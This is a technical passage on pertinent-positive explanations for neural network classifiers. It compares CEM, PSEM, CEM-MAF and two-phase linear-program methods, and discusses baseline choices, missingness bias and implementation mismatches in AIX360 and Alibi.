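Artelt and Hammer apply the two-stage idea to PPs. Their notation uses δ for what is removed, but with δ as the kept part, as before, the first phase looks for a sparse solution:

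$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\delta) = t_0$$

Here $h$ is the classifier's decision and $t_0$ the original class. Let $I$ be the set of features that are still on afterwards, meaning further from zero than a small tolerance ε. The second phase moves these back towards their original values while the others stay off:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i \in I} |\delta_i - x_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\delta) = t_0, \quad |\delta_i| \leq \epsilon \text{ for } i \notin I$$

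For the toy image, the first phase gives (0.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second gives (1, 0, 0, 0). Neither phase needs a β or a $c$, because the class is set as a constraint and each phase minimises only one quantity.

For a linear classifier, both phases are linear programs, meaning the objective and all the constraints are linear. With two classes, the condition on the class is a single inequality, $w \cdot \delta + b \geq \epsilon'$, where a small positive $\epsilon'$ keeps the answer off the boundary. With more classes, there is one such inequality per rival class. Absolute values aren't linear, so the standard trick is to replace each $|\delta_i|$ with a new variable $u_i$ and require $u_i \geq \delta_i$ and $u_i \geq -\delta_i$. Minimising $u_i$ then makes it equal to $|\delta_i|$. Standard solvers find an optimal solution to a linear program efficiently.

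Artelt and Hammer tested the method on four small tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), and GLVQ, which assigns each input to the class of its nearest prototype. They left out inputs for which the empty explanation would already do. This table gives the average total distance of the kept features from their original values, before and after the second phase:

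| Dataset | Logistic regression | QDA | GLVQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4 features) | 0.62 → 0.01 | 2.01 → 0.11 | 0.57 → 0.14 |
| House prices (9) | 0.53 → 0.00 | 1.59 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.37 |
| Wine (13) | 0.61 → 0.00 | 3.54 → 0.45 | 1.05 → 0.05 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 0.89 → 0.89 | 9.42 → 0.61 | 2.59 → 2.59 |

The second phase removed more than half of the shrinkage in ten of the twelve cases. With logistic regression, a single feature was enough on every dataset, matching the exact minimum with features at their original values. That minimum is easy to compute for a linear classifier.

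The breast cancer data are the exception, and Artelt and Hammer suspect badly chosen hyperparameters. For logistic regression, there is another possible explanation. When a linear classifier needs only one feature, the second phase either restores that feature completely or can't move it at all. It can't move the feature if the original value wasn't enough for the class, in which case the first phase must have made the feature stronger than it was originally. The formulas above allow this because limits on the features are optional, but CEM does not.

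I would read another of their results differently as well.

They report that pertinent positives (PPs) and pertinent negatives (PNs) share few features, and take this as a sign that the two are informative together. But for logistic regression, each PP had one feature and the average overlap was 1.0. For QDA on the breast cancer data, the PPs kept 12.62 features on average and the overlap was also 12.62. PP size and overlap match on the other datasets too, so for these two classifiers every feature in a PP was also in the PN. L1 should produce this result with a two-class linear classifier, because using the feature with the largest weight minimizes the penalty both for keeping the class and for changing it.

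The second phase can't correct a poor choice of features made in the first. For the image (0.1, 1, 1, 0), with brightness capped at the original values, the first phase keeps all three nonzero pixels, and the second restores the entire image. The relaxed lasso has the same weakness. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) points out that it inherits the lasso's choice of variables, which is often not the best one. Even so, *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) found that it performed on par with the best method in every scenario tested.

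### Raising β on a neural network

In the toy table, a higher β always gives a smaller set, and each set lies inside the one before. One might hope to get a series of ever smaller PPs for a real network in the same way. Part of this hope has a solid basis. Let $a$ and $p$ be the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm of the best image at β, and $a'$ and $p'$ those of the best image at a higher value β′. Each image is the cheapest at its own setting, so

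$$\beta a + p \leq \beta a' + p' \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta' a' + p' \leq \beta' a + p$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta' - \beta)(a' - a) \leq 0$, so the total brightness can't increase as β increases. This holds for any classifier, provided sufficiency is a strict requirement and the solver finds the true optimum.

CEM meets neither condition. Its solver can get stuck in a local optimum. Each run also searches for its own value of $c$, as Seldon's code shows, so changing β also changes the weight on the class requirement. The effect of β also depends on the solver. When Chen and colleagues solved the problem a different way for their similar attack, changing β hardly affected the results.

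Even with a perfect solver, strengthening the penalty guarantees only that the total brightness of the selected pixels doesn't rise. The number of pixels could still go up, because several faint pixels can have a lower total than one bright one. The pixels selected under a stronger penalty also need not be a subset of those selected under a weaker one.

In *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, Luss and Dhurandhar (2021) ran CEM on 64 newsgroup posts, where the features are words, with four increasingly strong sparsity penalties. The average number of words kept fell from 44.6 to 3.6 at the second setting, then rose to 6.0 and 6.8 as the penalty increased further.

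CEM's result can be far from minimal. For one post about amplifiers, it kept 19 word stems, including "circuit", "resist" and "switch". The paper's alternative method needed only three, "amplifi", "bia" and "temperatur", none of which was among CEM's 19.

Other researchers avoid the problem by fixing the size of the answer in advance. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the network's response, the mask's size and its smoothness are not measured in comparable units, so there is no clear way to compare masks made with different weights on these terms. They instead look for the mask of a given area that gives the highest class score, try areas from 5% to 80% of the image, and take the smallest area that reaches a chosen score. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) can limit the number of nonzero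 mask values directly. In each round, its algorithm keeps a set number of the highest values and sets the rest to zero. Brightness is then not penalized, but someone has to choose the number.

Fixing the size doesn't make the sets nested either. Fong and colleagues compute each mask independently, so the best 5% of an image needn't lie inside the best 10%. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, note that a solution for one size may be poor at others. One of their methods therefore looks for a single ordering of the pixels that works well on average across all sizes. The first 50 pixels in an ordering always include the first 20, so its sets are nested. But the method uses a table with a row and a column for every pixel, which means about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit and 2.5 billion for a 224 × 224 image.

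### Forcing the sets to nest

Luss and Dhurandhar's own solution is the Path-Sufficient Explanations Method (PSEM). It starts from the full image, $\delta_0 = x_0$, and computes each explanation from the previous one:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{X},\; \delta \leq \delta_{i-1}} \; c \cdot f_\kappa(\delta) + \beta_i\|\delta\|_1 + \eta\|\delta - \delta_{i-1}\|_2^2$$

The method differs from CEM in two ways. No pixel may be brighter than it was in the previous explanation, so a pixel that has gone dark stays dark. The squared term, weighted by η, now measures the distance from the previous explanation instead of from a blank image, which discourages big jumps. The penalty $\beta_i$ rises from step to step, and the classifier must still assign every explanation to the original class.

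The toy image shows a drawback of this. With η = 1, κ = 0 and sufficiency as a strict requirement, $\beta_1 = 1$ lowers all three pixels to 0.5, and the score is 0.6. With $\beta_2 = 2$, the result is (0.5, 0.45, 0, 0), which is on the decision boundary. The path stops there because dimming either pixel would change the predicted class. Pixel 1 would be enough without pixel 2, but only at a brightness of 0.8, and PSEM doesn't allow it to get brighter again. In CEM's answers in the earlier table, pixel 1 does get brighter, going from 0.51 to 0.80 as β increases and the other pixels fade.

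For colour photographs, PSEM switches whole superpixels on or off. Luss and Dhurandhar compared it with CEM on 95 face photographs from the CelebA dataset, with four levels of sparsity. They measured feature consistency, the percentage of superpixels in each explanation that were also in the one before:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, superpixels kept | 44.9 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 21.5 |
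| CEM, feature consistency | – | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| PSEM, superpixels kept | 149.4 | 68.8 | 27.8 | 23.5 |
| PSEM, feature consistency | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CEM's explanations barely shrink after step 2, but about half of their content changes with each step. A single CEM explanation at a single β is therefore one of several quite different answers. The sets still overlap more than random ones would. These photographs seem to have at least 160 superpixels each, so two random sets of this size would share only about 15%.

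PSEM's constraint guarantees its 100%, so that figure is not an empirical result. The constraint also led to longer explanations for the newsgroup posts, where PSEM's final explanations averaged 7.3 words, compared with 3.6 for CEM at its second setting. On CelebA, the two methods' final explanations were about the same size.

The guarantee means that if the smallest explanation is too sparse to interpret, the user can turn to a larger one that contains it and keeps the class. This is an advantage over CEM, and in a small user study people told an accurate model from an inaccurate one more often with PSEM. But the guarantee covers only the four or five explanations on the path. A set between two of them may well get a different class, and the gaps are wide. On CelebA, the step from the second explanation to the third removes 41 superpixels on average.

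Luss and Dhurandhar also argue that a smooth path eliminates sets that are sufficient only by accident. In one photograph of a young woman, PSEM selects the forehead and CEM selects the cheek, and they consider the forehead a better indicator of age. But the classifier assigned the original class to both, so their preference comes from what people know about ageing, not from evidence the path provided about the network.

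It is also unclear how many sufficient sets the path can rule out. With a linear classifier, it rules out none. Fading the toy image gradually into any of its sufficient sets changes the score linearly from 3.6 to its final value and keeps the image in class A, so {1} and {2, 3} both lie at the end of a smooth path. A neural network could behave differently, but consistency within one path can't show that. A better test would be to run PSEM several times with different values of β and η and check whether the paths end at the same set.

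Small steps don't keep the explanations realistic either. Luss and Dhurandhar applied both methods to credit records, where "dimming" means lowering a number. One applicant's oldest account was 207 months old, and the average age of the accounts was 88 months. CEM cut the age of the oldest account to 1.1 months and left the average at 88. PSEM lowered it gradually, to 192, 175, 171 and 166 months, but then dropped it to 11.3 in the last step, also with an average of 88. Both results are impossible, because an applicant's oldest account can't be younger than the average.

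## What replaces the removed pixels

In some kinds of data, a removed feature has a natural baseline value. In the invoices that Dhurandhar and colleagues studied, each feature records whether some event occurred, such as the vendor being registered, so switching a feature off gives an invoice that could exist. Text is similar, since a missing word is one the writer didn't use. Pixels have no such value. Black is background in MNIST, but in a photograph it may be a tyre, a pupil or the night sky. Computing a PP for an image therefore requires choosing what replaces the removed pixels, and this choice can change the PP completely.

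### One image, three baselines

The toy classifier has a linear score, so the effect of the baseline is easy to write down. With kept set $S$, baseline $b$ and pixel weights $w_i$, the score is

$$s(S) = s(b) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

The search starts from the score of the blank image, $s(b)$. Each kept pixel then adds its weight times its distance from the baseline. For the image (1, 1, 1, 0), three shades give three different results:

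| Baseline | Score of blank image | Gain from keeping pixel 1, 2, 3, 4 | Subset-minimal kept sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −2.4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | {1} and {2, 3} |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −1.4 | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 2 | {1}, {4} and {2, 3} |
| White (1) | −0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | {4} |

The PPs for the black and white baselines share no pixels, although the image and the classifier are the same. Keeping a pixel that already has the baseline value changes nothing, so a subset-minimal set never includes one. With a black baseline, a PP therefore can't show that a classifier relies on something black, such as the patches around a panda's eyes.

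That information moves to the other half of the explanation. Changing the baseline from black to white turns pixel 4 from the pertinent negative into the pertinent positive. The bright pixels become the pertinent negative, because blacking out pixel 1 and dimming pixel 2 by 30% changes the class to B.

For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most prominent pixel value, such as the median or mode, as "no signal". In the toy image, three of the four pixels are white, so the median and mode are both white and the PP is the one dark pixel. The rule should work well for a small bird against a plain sky, but if the bird fills most of the frame, its colour becomes the baseline and the sky counts as the signal.

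Alibi can instead use the median or mean of each feature over the training data. Seldon calls this naive and stresses that domain knowledge matters. A comment in Seldon's code lists a more principled choice, a region equally distant from the different classes, as future work. This would be difficult for the toy classifier. A uniform image of brightness $v$ scores $2v - 2.4$, which reaches zero only at 1.2, brighter than white, so no uniform shade is neutral between A and B. A neutral baseline would have to be a pattern such as (0.8, 0, 0, 0), which already contains image content.

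### Which value counts as absent in the code

The CEM paper describes black pixels in MNIST as having the value zero, but its supplement codes pixels from −0.5 to 0.5, so black is −0.5 and zero is mid-grey. The supplement also gives the range of values in a PP as 0 to 0.5. If these values are taken literally, a removed pixel turns mid-grey instead of black.

The trouble comes from running the classifier on δ alone, which is only right if the baseline is zero. Artelt and Hammer point out that one can always subtract a constant $b$ from the input to allow for other default values. But someone then has to add $b$ back before the classifier gets the image, so the class scores should come from

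$$\mathrm{Pred}(b + \delta) \quad \text{and not} \quad \mathrm{Pred}(\delta)$$

IBM's toolkit AIX360 has handled this both ways. An earlier version of its MNIST tutorial, *CEM MNIST.ipynb*, passes δ directly to a network trained on pixels coded from −0.5 to 0.5. The program computes δ by subtracting a remainder from the original image, so a white pixel with a black remainder gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. δ therefore measures brightness from 0 to 1, and every pixel reaches the network 0.5 too bright, which turns black into mid-grey and puts white outside the range used in training.

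The tutorial's log confirms this. In one snapshot, the values in δ add up to 32.4 and their squares to 21.7. If no value were above 0.5, the squares could add up to at most half of 32.4, or 16.2, so some pixels must have been brighter than white.

A user would see no sign of a problem in the output. The plotting code draws zeros as black, so the PP appears as light strokes on a black background. The PP also passes the test, scoring 12.5 for the digit 3 and 2.3 for the runner-up.

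The later version of *CEM MNIST.ipynb*, the source of the log discussed earlier, adds an offset of 0.5 that makes removed pixels black. This seems to correct the classifier's input but not the autoencoder's. For a blank PP, the autoencoder loss is 1,166.2 in both versions, although the classifier now receives black instead of grey. The PN search gives clearer evidence, with a loss of 2,679 for the unaltered digit in the later log and about 42 for slightly altered copies of it in the earlier one. Since the network and the digit are the same, the most likely reason is that the autoencoder now receives images that are too bright by half the pixel range, which would mean that the term meant to keep explanations realistic is computed on the wrong image.

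Alibi has a parameter for the "no information" value, but its code uses it only to decide which direction a feature may change in. The classifier receives the original minus the remainder, so a removed feature is always zero, whatever value the user sets.

| Implementation | Pixel coding | What the classifier receives for a removed pixel |
|---|---|---|
| CEM supplement | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0, mid-grey |
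| AIX360, earlier version | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0, mid-grey |
| AIX360, later version | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5, black |
| Alibi | 0 to 1 | 0, black |
| Alibi | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0, mid-grey |

With Alibi, coding the pixels from 0 to 1 avoids the problem. The errors can be worse with tabular data. Suppose a feature has the value 130 and the user sets its training median, 100, as the "no information" value. The code keeps the remainder at least as close to 100 as the original is, so between 70 and 130. The classifier then receives 130 minus the remainder, which is between 0 and 60. It gets 0 instead of 100 for a removed feature, and it can never get the original 130.

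The resulting PPs are still correct, since the network does assign those images to the original class. But a reader who mistakes the background for black will misunderstand which background the kept strokes were sufficient against.

### When nothing needs to be kept

When black replaces the removed pixels, every class B image in the toy case has an empty PP. Switching to another plain shade doesn't help, because every plain shade scores below zero.

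The same thing probably happens with a real network. The AIX360 log includes the score of the digit that outscores 3 on the black image, 1.04, but not which digit it is. However, *CEM MNIST.ipynb* contains all ten scores for an image that differs from black only in the few pixels of the PN. That image scores 1.06 for the digit 1 and no more than 0.23 for any other. So the network most likely classifies a black image as a 1, and with κ = 0 every image it classifies as a 1 would have an empty PP.

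The network's scores give the near-black image only a 27% probability of being a 1, so requiring a margin can rule out the empty answer. The lead on that image is 0.83, just short of the κ = 0.9 used in the tutorial. A margin doesn't help in the toy case, because the image (0, 1, 0, 0) belongs to class B by 0.4 and the black image by 2.4. Any κ large enough to exclude the black image also excludes the original image.

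Artelt and Hammer object to empty PPs partly because all features are then equally unnecessary, so nothing singles out the relevant ones. One of their remedies is to force some features to stay on. For the image (0, 1, 0, 0), this would produce {2}, since pixel 2 is the only one that isn't already black. But pixel 2 has a positive weight, so it counts towards class A, and the forced PP would give the only evidence against class B as the reason for it. Their other remedy, giving just the PN, seems safer here.

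Luss and Dhurandhar argue instead that a very sparse or odd explanation doesn't necessarily mean the model is untrustworthy, because a classifier has to put even a blank image into some class. Judging trustworthiness requires knowing how the model behaves on more realistic inputs, so they compute a path of larger explanations.

In one of their examples, a network classified a post about a "mind machine", a relaxation device, as being about cars instead of medicine. Input Reduction, which deletes one word at a time as long as the class stays the same, deleted every word and left an empty explanation. On the same post, CEM kept 18 word stems and PSEM kept seven. CEM's search starts from the empty input, so it should have found the empty explanation too. CEM might have required a margin that the empty input didn't meet, or its search might have failed to return the best solution.

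The empty result is arguably more informative about this mistake than the 18 words. It shows that the network assigns "cars" by default when there are no words at all. Perhaps the post contained little that the network associated with any newsgroup, so the prediction stayed at the default. An empty PP is a poor guide to which features matter, but it shows which class needs no evidence, which may well be useful to someone looking for faults in a classifier.

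### Masked photographs are out of distribution

Blacking out part of an MNIST digit gives another image with light strokes on black. Doing the same to a photograph gives an image that no camera produces, with large flat areas and sharp edges around what remains. Such an image is out of distribution, meaning unlike the images the classifier was trained on. Kelly and colleagues say that virtually every masked image their tool ReX creates is out of distribution. ReX sets the removed pixels to zero after preprocessing, the step that rescales an image for the network, so the replacement colour isn't necessarily black. If preprocessing subtracts an average colour, for example, zero represents that colour.

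*Missingness bias* refers to the errors caused by using such replacements for missing pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out regions shifts a network's predictions towards unrelated classes and hinders its use of the parts that remain. In one example, a convolutional network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after random regions were removed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) remarks that this isn't totally unreasonable given the masking pattern. The network seems to have relied on that pattern rather than on what was left of the worm.

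The textbook concludes that writing the mean or any other fixed value into pixels doesn't necessarily remove information and can even add some. If erasing pixels only removed information, erasing random ones should do less damage on average than erasing the ones an explanation method ranks highest. In the experiments it discusses, erasing random pixels sometimes changed the classification more than erasing the highest-ranked ones did. The textbook's explanation is that the scattered holes themselves disrupted the classification.

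This matters more for PPs than for random masks, because the search chooses the mask to obtain the class. CEM's search can't brighten pixels, but it can create shapes by blacking them out. If a digit classifier labeled a plain white card as a 3, the search could black out everything except a region in the shape of a 3. The PP would look like a perfect explanation, even though the kept pixels were all plain white and contained no information about the digit. The search can also turn an 8 into a 3 by removing the left-hand side of both loops.

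Missingness bias also affects explanation methods that average over many masks. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* tested one of them, LIME, and found that the bias made its explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. That experiment didn't involve PPs, which avoid part of the problem because each is a claim about one masked image that anyone can check. The bias still casts doubt on whether a PP explains the network's decision on the original photograph. The kept pixels were enough on a grey background, but the network may have used others when the background was intact.

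### Do transformers solve the problem?

A convolutional network slides small filters over the whole image, including the masked areas and their edges. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector called a token. Leaving out a patch's token removes the patch without needing a colour to replace it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this substantially reduces the bias. With regions of the flatworm missing, a small ViT either kept its original prediction or switched to a label that fitted the visible parts.

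Dropping tokens has limits as a way to find pertinent positives. The smallest unit is a whole patch, often 16 × 16 pixels, so the method can't isolate a thin line. A very short list of tokens may also be out of distribution for a network trained only on full sets. A transformer given no image tokens still outputs some class, so the empty set remains a sufficient explanation for that class.

When masking uses a flat value for every network, transformers have no consistent advantage. Kelly and colleagues measured how much of an image ReX had to keep for the original class to come out on top, using three models of each of five architectures:

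| Architecture | Type | Average share of the image kept |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | convolutional | 23–25% |
| ResNet | convolutional | 13–14% |
| ViT | transformer | 10–16% |
| EVA | transformer | 5–7% |
| ConvNext-V2 | convolutional | 5–8% |

The convolutional ConvNext-V2 models needed about as little of the image as the EVA transformers, while one of the ViTs needed more than any of the ResNets. Convolution alone therefore doesn't explain the differences. The models also differ in size, training data and input resolution, so the table can't isolate the cause.

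The team reads these figures mainly as a measure of "concentration", meaning how few pixels capture the essence of an image for a given model. They also suggest that the size of a kept set indicates how robust a model is to this kind of unfamiliar image. These readings compete because an Inception model that classifies images with large grey areas poorly would need more of the photograph to recover the class, even if it relied on the same features as the other models when the photograph was intact. Repeating the measurement with several baselines could separate the two, since a ranking that changed with the baseline would point to a difference in tolerance for masks.

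The team defends the masks by citing earlier findings that ReX's kept sets almost always lie inside or overlap the region people marked as the object. This suggests that the networks aren't just guessing when they classify masked images. But it is weak evidence about the exact pixels, because a set covering a tenth of the image can easily overlap a large object.

### Better fillings and what they cost

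The mean is the simplest alternative to black. It avoids extreme values and usually gives softer edges, but an average pixel isn't the same as an unknown one. The two-pixel classifier from earlier, for example, has the score $4x_1(1 - x_1) + x_2 - 0.9$. If both pixels are always either 0 or 1 in real images, equally often, the first term is zero for every real image and none scores above 0.1. The mean image (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.6, which puts it in class A, so every class A image has an empty PP. Averaging the scores of real images would give −0.4 instead, but that requires running the classifier many times rather than once.

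Blurring keeps the colours of the photograph and avoids hard edges, which is presumably why Rathore and Tadepalli blur whatever lies outside their kept superpixels. However, a blurred object is still partly visible. If the four toy pixels form a row and blurring replaces each with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours, the image (1, 1, 1, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0.67, 0.5), which scores 1.27 and still belongs to class A. The blur preserves enough of the image that no pixel needs to be kept.

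A stronger blur removes more, and in the limit every pixel takes the image's average brightness of 0.75. The blank image then scores −0.9, and the subset-minimal sets are {4}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, a list that none of the three plain shades produced. The choice of blur strength therefore affects the PP, just as the choice of shade does.

Generative infilling uses a second model, trained on similar images, to fill the gaps with plausible content. The completed image can look entirely natural, which avoids the flat areas and hard edges. The empty explanation is also less likely to count as sufficient, because when no pixels are kept, the model generates a different image each time, and these images will fall into different classes instead of one default class.

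The drawback is that the explanation now depends on what the generator can reconstruct. Suppose that in the training images, toy pixels 1, 2 and 3 always have the same brightness and pixel 4 always has the opposite one. A good generator can then restore the whole image (1, 1, 1, 0) from any single pixel, so each of the four pixels is sufficient by itself, including pixel 3 with its small weight. A fifth pixel that always matches pixel 1 but has a weight of zero would also be sufficient, although the classifier ignores it. In a photograph, a collar might be enough for the generator to fill in a dog, and the collar would then count as a PP for "dog" even if the classifier had learned nothing about collars.

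This problem is worse for PPs than for methods that remove a single object. ReX kept between 5% and 25% of each image on average, so with sets of that size a generator would have to invent the remaining 75% to 95%. It would also be slow. CEM runs up to 9,000 iterations for one PP, and each would need at least one infilled image. Since the filling is random, a single one proves little, and the natural test becomes how often the class survives over many fillings. (Robust sufficiency is stricter still, because it requires the class to survive every allowed filling.)

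Finally, one can keep the mask and change the classifier. If its training includes images with random parts masked out, masked images are no longer out of distribution. Given a blank image, a well-trained network should then base its prediction on how common each class is, so only the most common class would have an empty PP.

But the result explains the retrained network, which may have learned to rely on other features because the usual ones were often missing. It may not show why the original classifier rejected a particular image. Retraining also requires the training data and computing power, which an outside auditor seldom has. And it prepares the network only for the kinds of masks used in training. If those were large grey squares, the scattered single pixels that CEM keeps would still be outside its training data.

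## Realistic explanations and colour photographs

Retraining the classifier is one way to stop masked images from being out of distribution. CEM leaves the classifier unchanged and pushes the kept part to resemble the training data. It uses an autoencoder to do this for handwritten digits.

### What the autoencoder adds

The autoencoder that Dhurandhar and colleagues used for MNIST compresses the 784 brightness values of a digit into a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 numbers, and expands these back to full size. It can't store everything, so it has to learn the regularities of handwritten digits, such as strokes of a fairly constant width. It should then rebuild an ordinary stroke well and a scatter of single pixels badly. The reconstruction error measures the difference between the input and the rebuilt image, and γ sets its weight in the PP objective.

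Suppose that pixels 1 and 2 of the toy image are always equally bright in the training data, like two halves of one stroke. An autoencoder can then store only their average. Given (1, 0, 0, 0), it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is an error of 0.5. In general the error is $(\delta_1 - \delta_2)^2/2$, so reducing it means dimming the brighter pixel of the pair and brightening the other. With an L1 penalty of β = 0.1, no squared L2 term, and sufficiency as a strict requirement, the answers are:

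| γ | Best kept image | Total brightness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 | (0.48, 0.48, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |

The second answer includes pixel 2, although the score is no higher than before. Pixel 2 is necessary in this answer only because the autoencoder term dimmed pixel 1, which is enough by itself at its original brightness. With pixel 1 dimmed, deleting pixel 2 would lower the score to −0.96, and the classifier would no longer predict the class.

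The MNIST results follow the same pattern. Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the pixels kept with the autoencoder (γ = 100) were a superset of those kept without it (γ = 0). For one handwritten 2, the version without the autoencoder kept a small part of the tail, while the autoencoder version kept a much thicker tail and more of the vertical curve. For a 3, both versions had the same shape, but the autoencoder version had thicker strokes. The team describes the two kinds of PP as equally good by the classifier's confidence, but the thicker ones as easier to interpret.

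The γ = 0 run obtained the class without the extra pixels, so they are there for the reader and can't be part of a minimal explanation of the decision. The evidence is at most a few dozen pictures, without pixel counts or confidence values, so how much the autoencoder typically adds is unknown. A reader who sees only the thick 2 won't learn that a small piece of its tail was enough for the classification, which is arguably the more surprising fact about the network.

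There is still a reasonable argument for the autoencoder. The network is 99.4% accurate on whole digits, but its response to a few stray pixels may have little to do with how it classifies a normal 2. A thicker stroke is at least somewhat closer to its training images. However, the autoencoder also learned from whole digits, so the most realistic image that CEM can build from a handwritten 2 is presumably the entire 2, which the PP was supposed to reduce. The choice of γ is therefore a compromise between legibility and minimality, and nothing about the classifier determines the right value.

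One could avoid the compromise by computing both versions and showing the added pixels in a second colour. The reader would then see a legible shape and which part of it was sufficient.

Dhurandhar and colleagues left the autoencoder out of their other two experiments. They didn't need it for the invoices, since any combination of invoice features is plausible. For the brain scans, they had only 293 subjects, too few to train a good autoencoder on inputs with 200 × 200 values.

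### From pixels to patches

*Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended CEM to colour photographs with a method called CEM-MAF, short for "Contrastive Explanations Method using Monotonic Attribute Functions". The paper dates from 2019, but its title and many of its numbers later changed. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same method at an earlier stage.

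CEM-MAF extends CEM mainly to handle pertinent negatives (PNs). CEM treats brightening pixels as adding to an image, but in a colour photograph this can remove content. If an object is darker than its background, brightening it to match the background makes it vanish, yet CEM would count that as an addition. CEM-MAF therefore defines addition through attributes such as "wearing lipstick" or "high cheekbones", and builds PNs with an image generator.

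For PPs the method divides the photograph into about 200 superpixels and looks for a mask that keeps few of them:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{M}(x_0)} \; \gamma \sum_i \max\{g_i(\delta) - g_i(x_0),\, 0\} + \beta\|M_\delta\|_1 - c \cdot \min\Big\{[f(\delta)]_{t_0} - \max_{i \neq t_0}[f(\delta)]_i,\; \kappa\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(x_0)$ is the set of all images that masking the original can produce, $M_\delta$ is the mask that produces δ, and $f$ gives the class scores. The last term is CEM's hinge loss with the signs rearranged. The L1 norm now applies to the mask instead of brightness.

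The first term is new, and its γ is unrelated to an autoencoder. Each attribute function $g_i$ measures how strongly an image shows some attribute, and the term penalises every attribute that the masked image shows more strongly than the original. For example, blacking out a blonde woman's hair might make a "black hair" detector respond, and the term would then penalise the mask for adding black hair that wasn't in the photograph.

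For faces, the team trained one small network for each of 11 attributes. Accuracy on 1,000 test photographs ranged from 93.5% for grey hair to 63.7% for an oval face, compared with 50% for random guessing. The skin lesion images had no labelled attributes, so the team trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that can also generate new images. The training encouraged the VAE's internal variables to separate different properties of a lesion. The team picked ten of these variables, which corresponded to size, roundness, darkness and how well defined the border was.

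The attribute penalty is potentially very strong. In the retitled version, γ is 100 and β is 0.01 for faces, so keeping all 200 superpixels adds 2 to the objective, as does a total rise of 0.02 in the attribute scores. Taken literally, these values penalise keeping most of the photograph less than a noticeable response to the mask from the attribute detectors. The detectors were trained on whole faces, so masked images are out of distribution for them as well.

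The rest of the procedure weakens this effect:

1. Let each superpixel's mask value vary between 0 and 1, and run ISTA, the version of FISTA without momentum. The 2020 version used 100 iterations and the retitled one 1,000, for each of nine values of $c$.
2. Among the masks that meet the class requirement, take the one with the smallest L1 norm.
3. Rank the superpixels by their mask values.
4. Start again from nothing and switch superpixels fully on in that order until the original class returns.

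Steps 2 and 4 ignore the attributes, so the penalty can influence which superpixels come first but not when the method stops. Step 4 also corrects the dimming that L1 causes, much as Artelt and Hammer's second phase does.

Step 4 doesn't guarantee a subset-minimal result. Suppose superpixels A, B and C rank in that order, and neither A alone nor A with B is sufficient. The method returns all three, even if B and C would be sufficient without A. Only the last superpixel added is sure to be necessary within the set, because the set was not sufficient without it. Testing each of the others would take one more run of the classifier per superpixel, which is little computation compared with the hundreds or thousands of iterations in step 1.

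The PP objective does not reward natural-looking images. It does not use the generator that makes PNs realistic. A PP is still a handful of patches with the rest of the image masked out, so any gain in legibility has to come from the patches themselves.

### Faces and skin lesions

Luss and colleagues compared the PPs with the regions that LIME and Grad-CAM select. Grad-CAM is a heat-map method that uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to locate the areas that raise a class score. The face classifier sorted photographs from CelebA into eight classes, which combine young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. The other classifier distinguished seven types of skin lesion. The table gives the average number of superpixels kept, with the share of images that retained their original class in brackets:

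| | CEM-MAF | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 version | 16.0 (100%) | 75.1 (30%) | 17.6 (30%) |
| Faces, retitled version | 11.1 (100%) | 66.0 (56.8%) | 32.0 (32.6%) |
| Lesions, 2020 version | 66.7 (100%) | 108.3 (100%) | 95.6 (50%) |
| Lesions, retitled version | 25.8 (100%) | 79.3 (98.9%) | 174 (97.4%) |

The retitled version is the better source because it used at least 100 images per dataset. The percentages in the 2020 version are all multiples of ten, which would fit a sample of ten images, the number the paper shows for each dataset. The smaller PPs in the retitled version might come from the longer optimisation, the lower β, a different margin or the larger sample.

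CEM-MAF scores 100% by construction, as CEM does, so the other two methods' low scores on faces are more informative. LIME kept a third of each face, six times as much as CEM-MAF, yet the classifier no longer predicted the original class in 43% of cases. Evidently, regions that each count in favour of a class are not always enough together when the rest of the image is missing.

The comparison isn't quite fair to LIME and Grad-CAM, though, because neither tries to find a sufficient set. Giving them CEM-MAF's last step, which adds superpixels in order of importance until the class returns, would bring all three to 100% and make the sizes directly comparable. The team did measure whether confidence rises as each method's superpixels are added one by one, on a scale where −1 is perfect. In the retitled version, CEM-MAF scored −0.57 on faces, LIME −0.41 and Grad-CAM 0.11. On greyscale pictures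 of shoes, LIME did better, scoring −0.58 to CEM-MAF's −0.41. So CEM-MAF's ordering seems better on colour photographs, but by less than the table suggests.

The face PPs mostly consist of patches of skin or hair. They include part of the smile for people who are smiling and leave out the mouth for people who aren't. A face with its mouth masked out has no smile in it, so the classifier needs no evidence from the mouth to classify the person as "not smiling".

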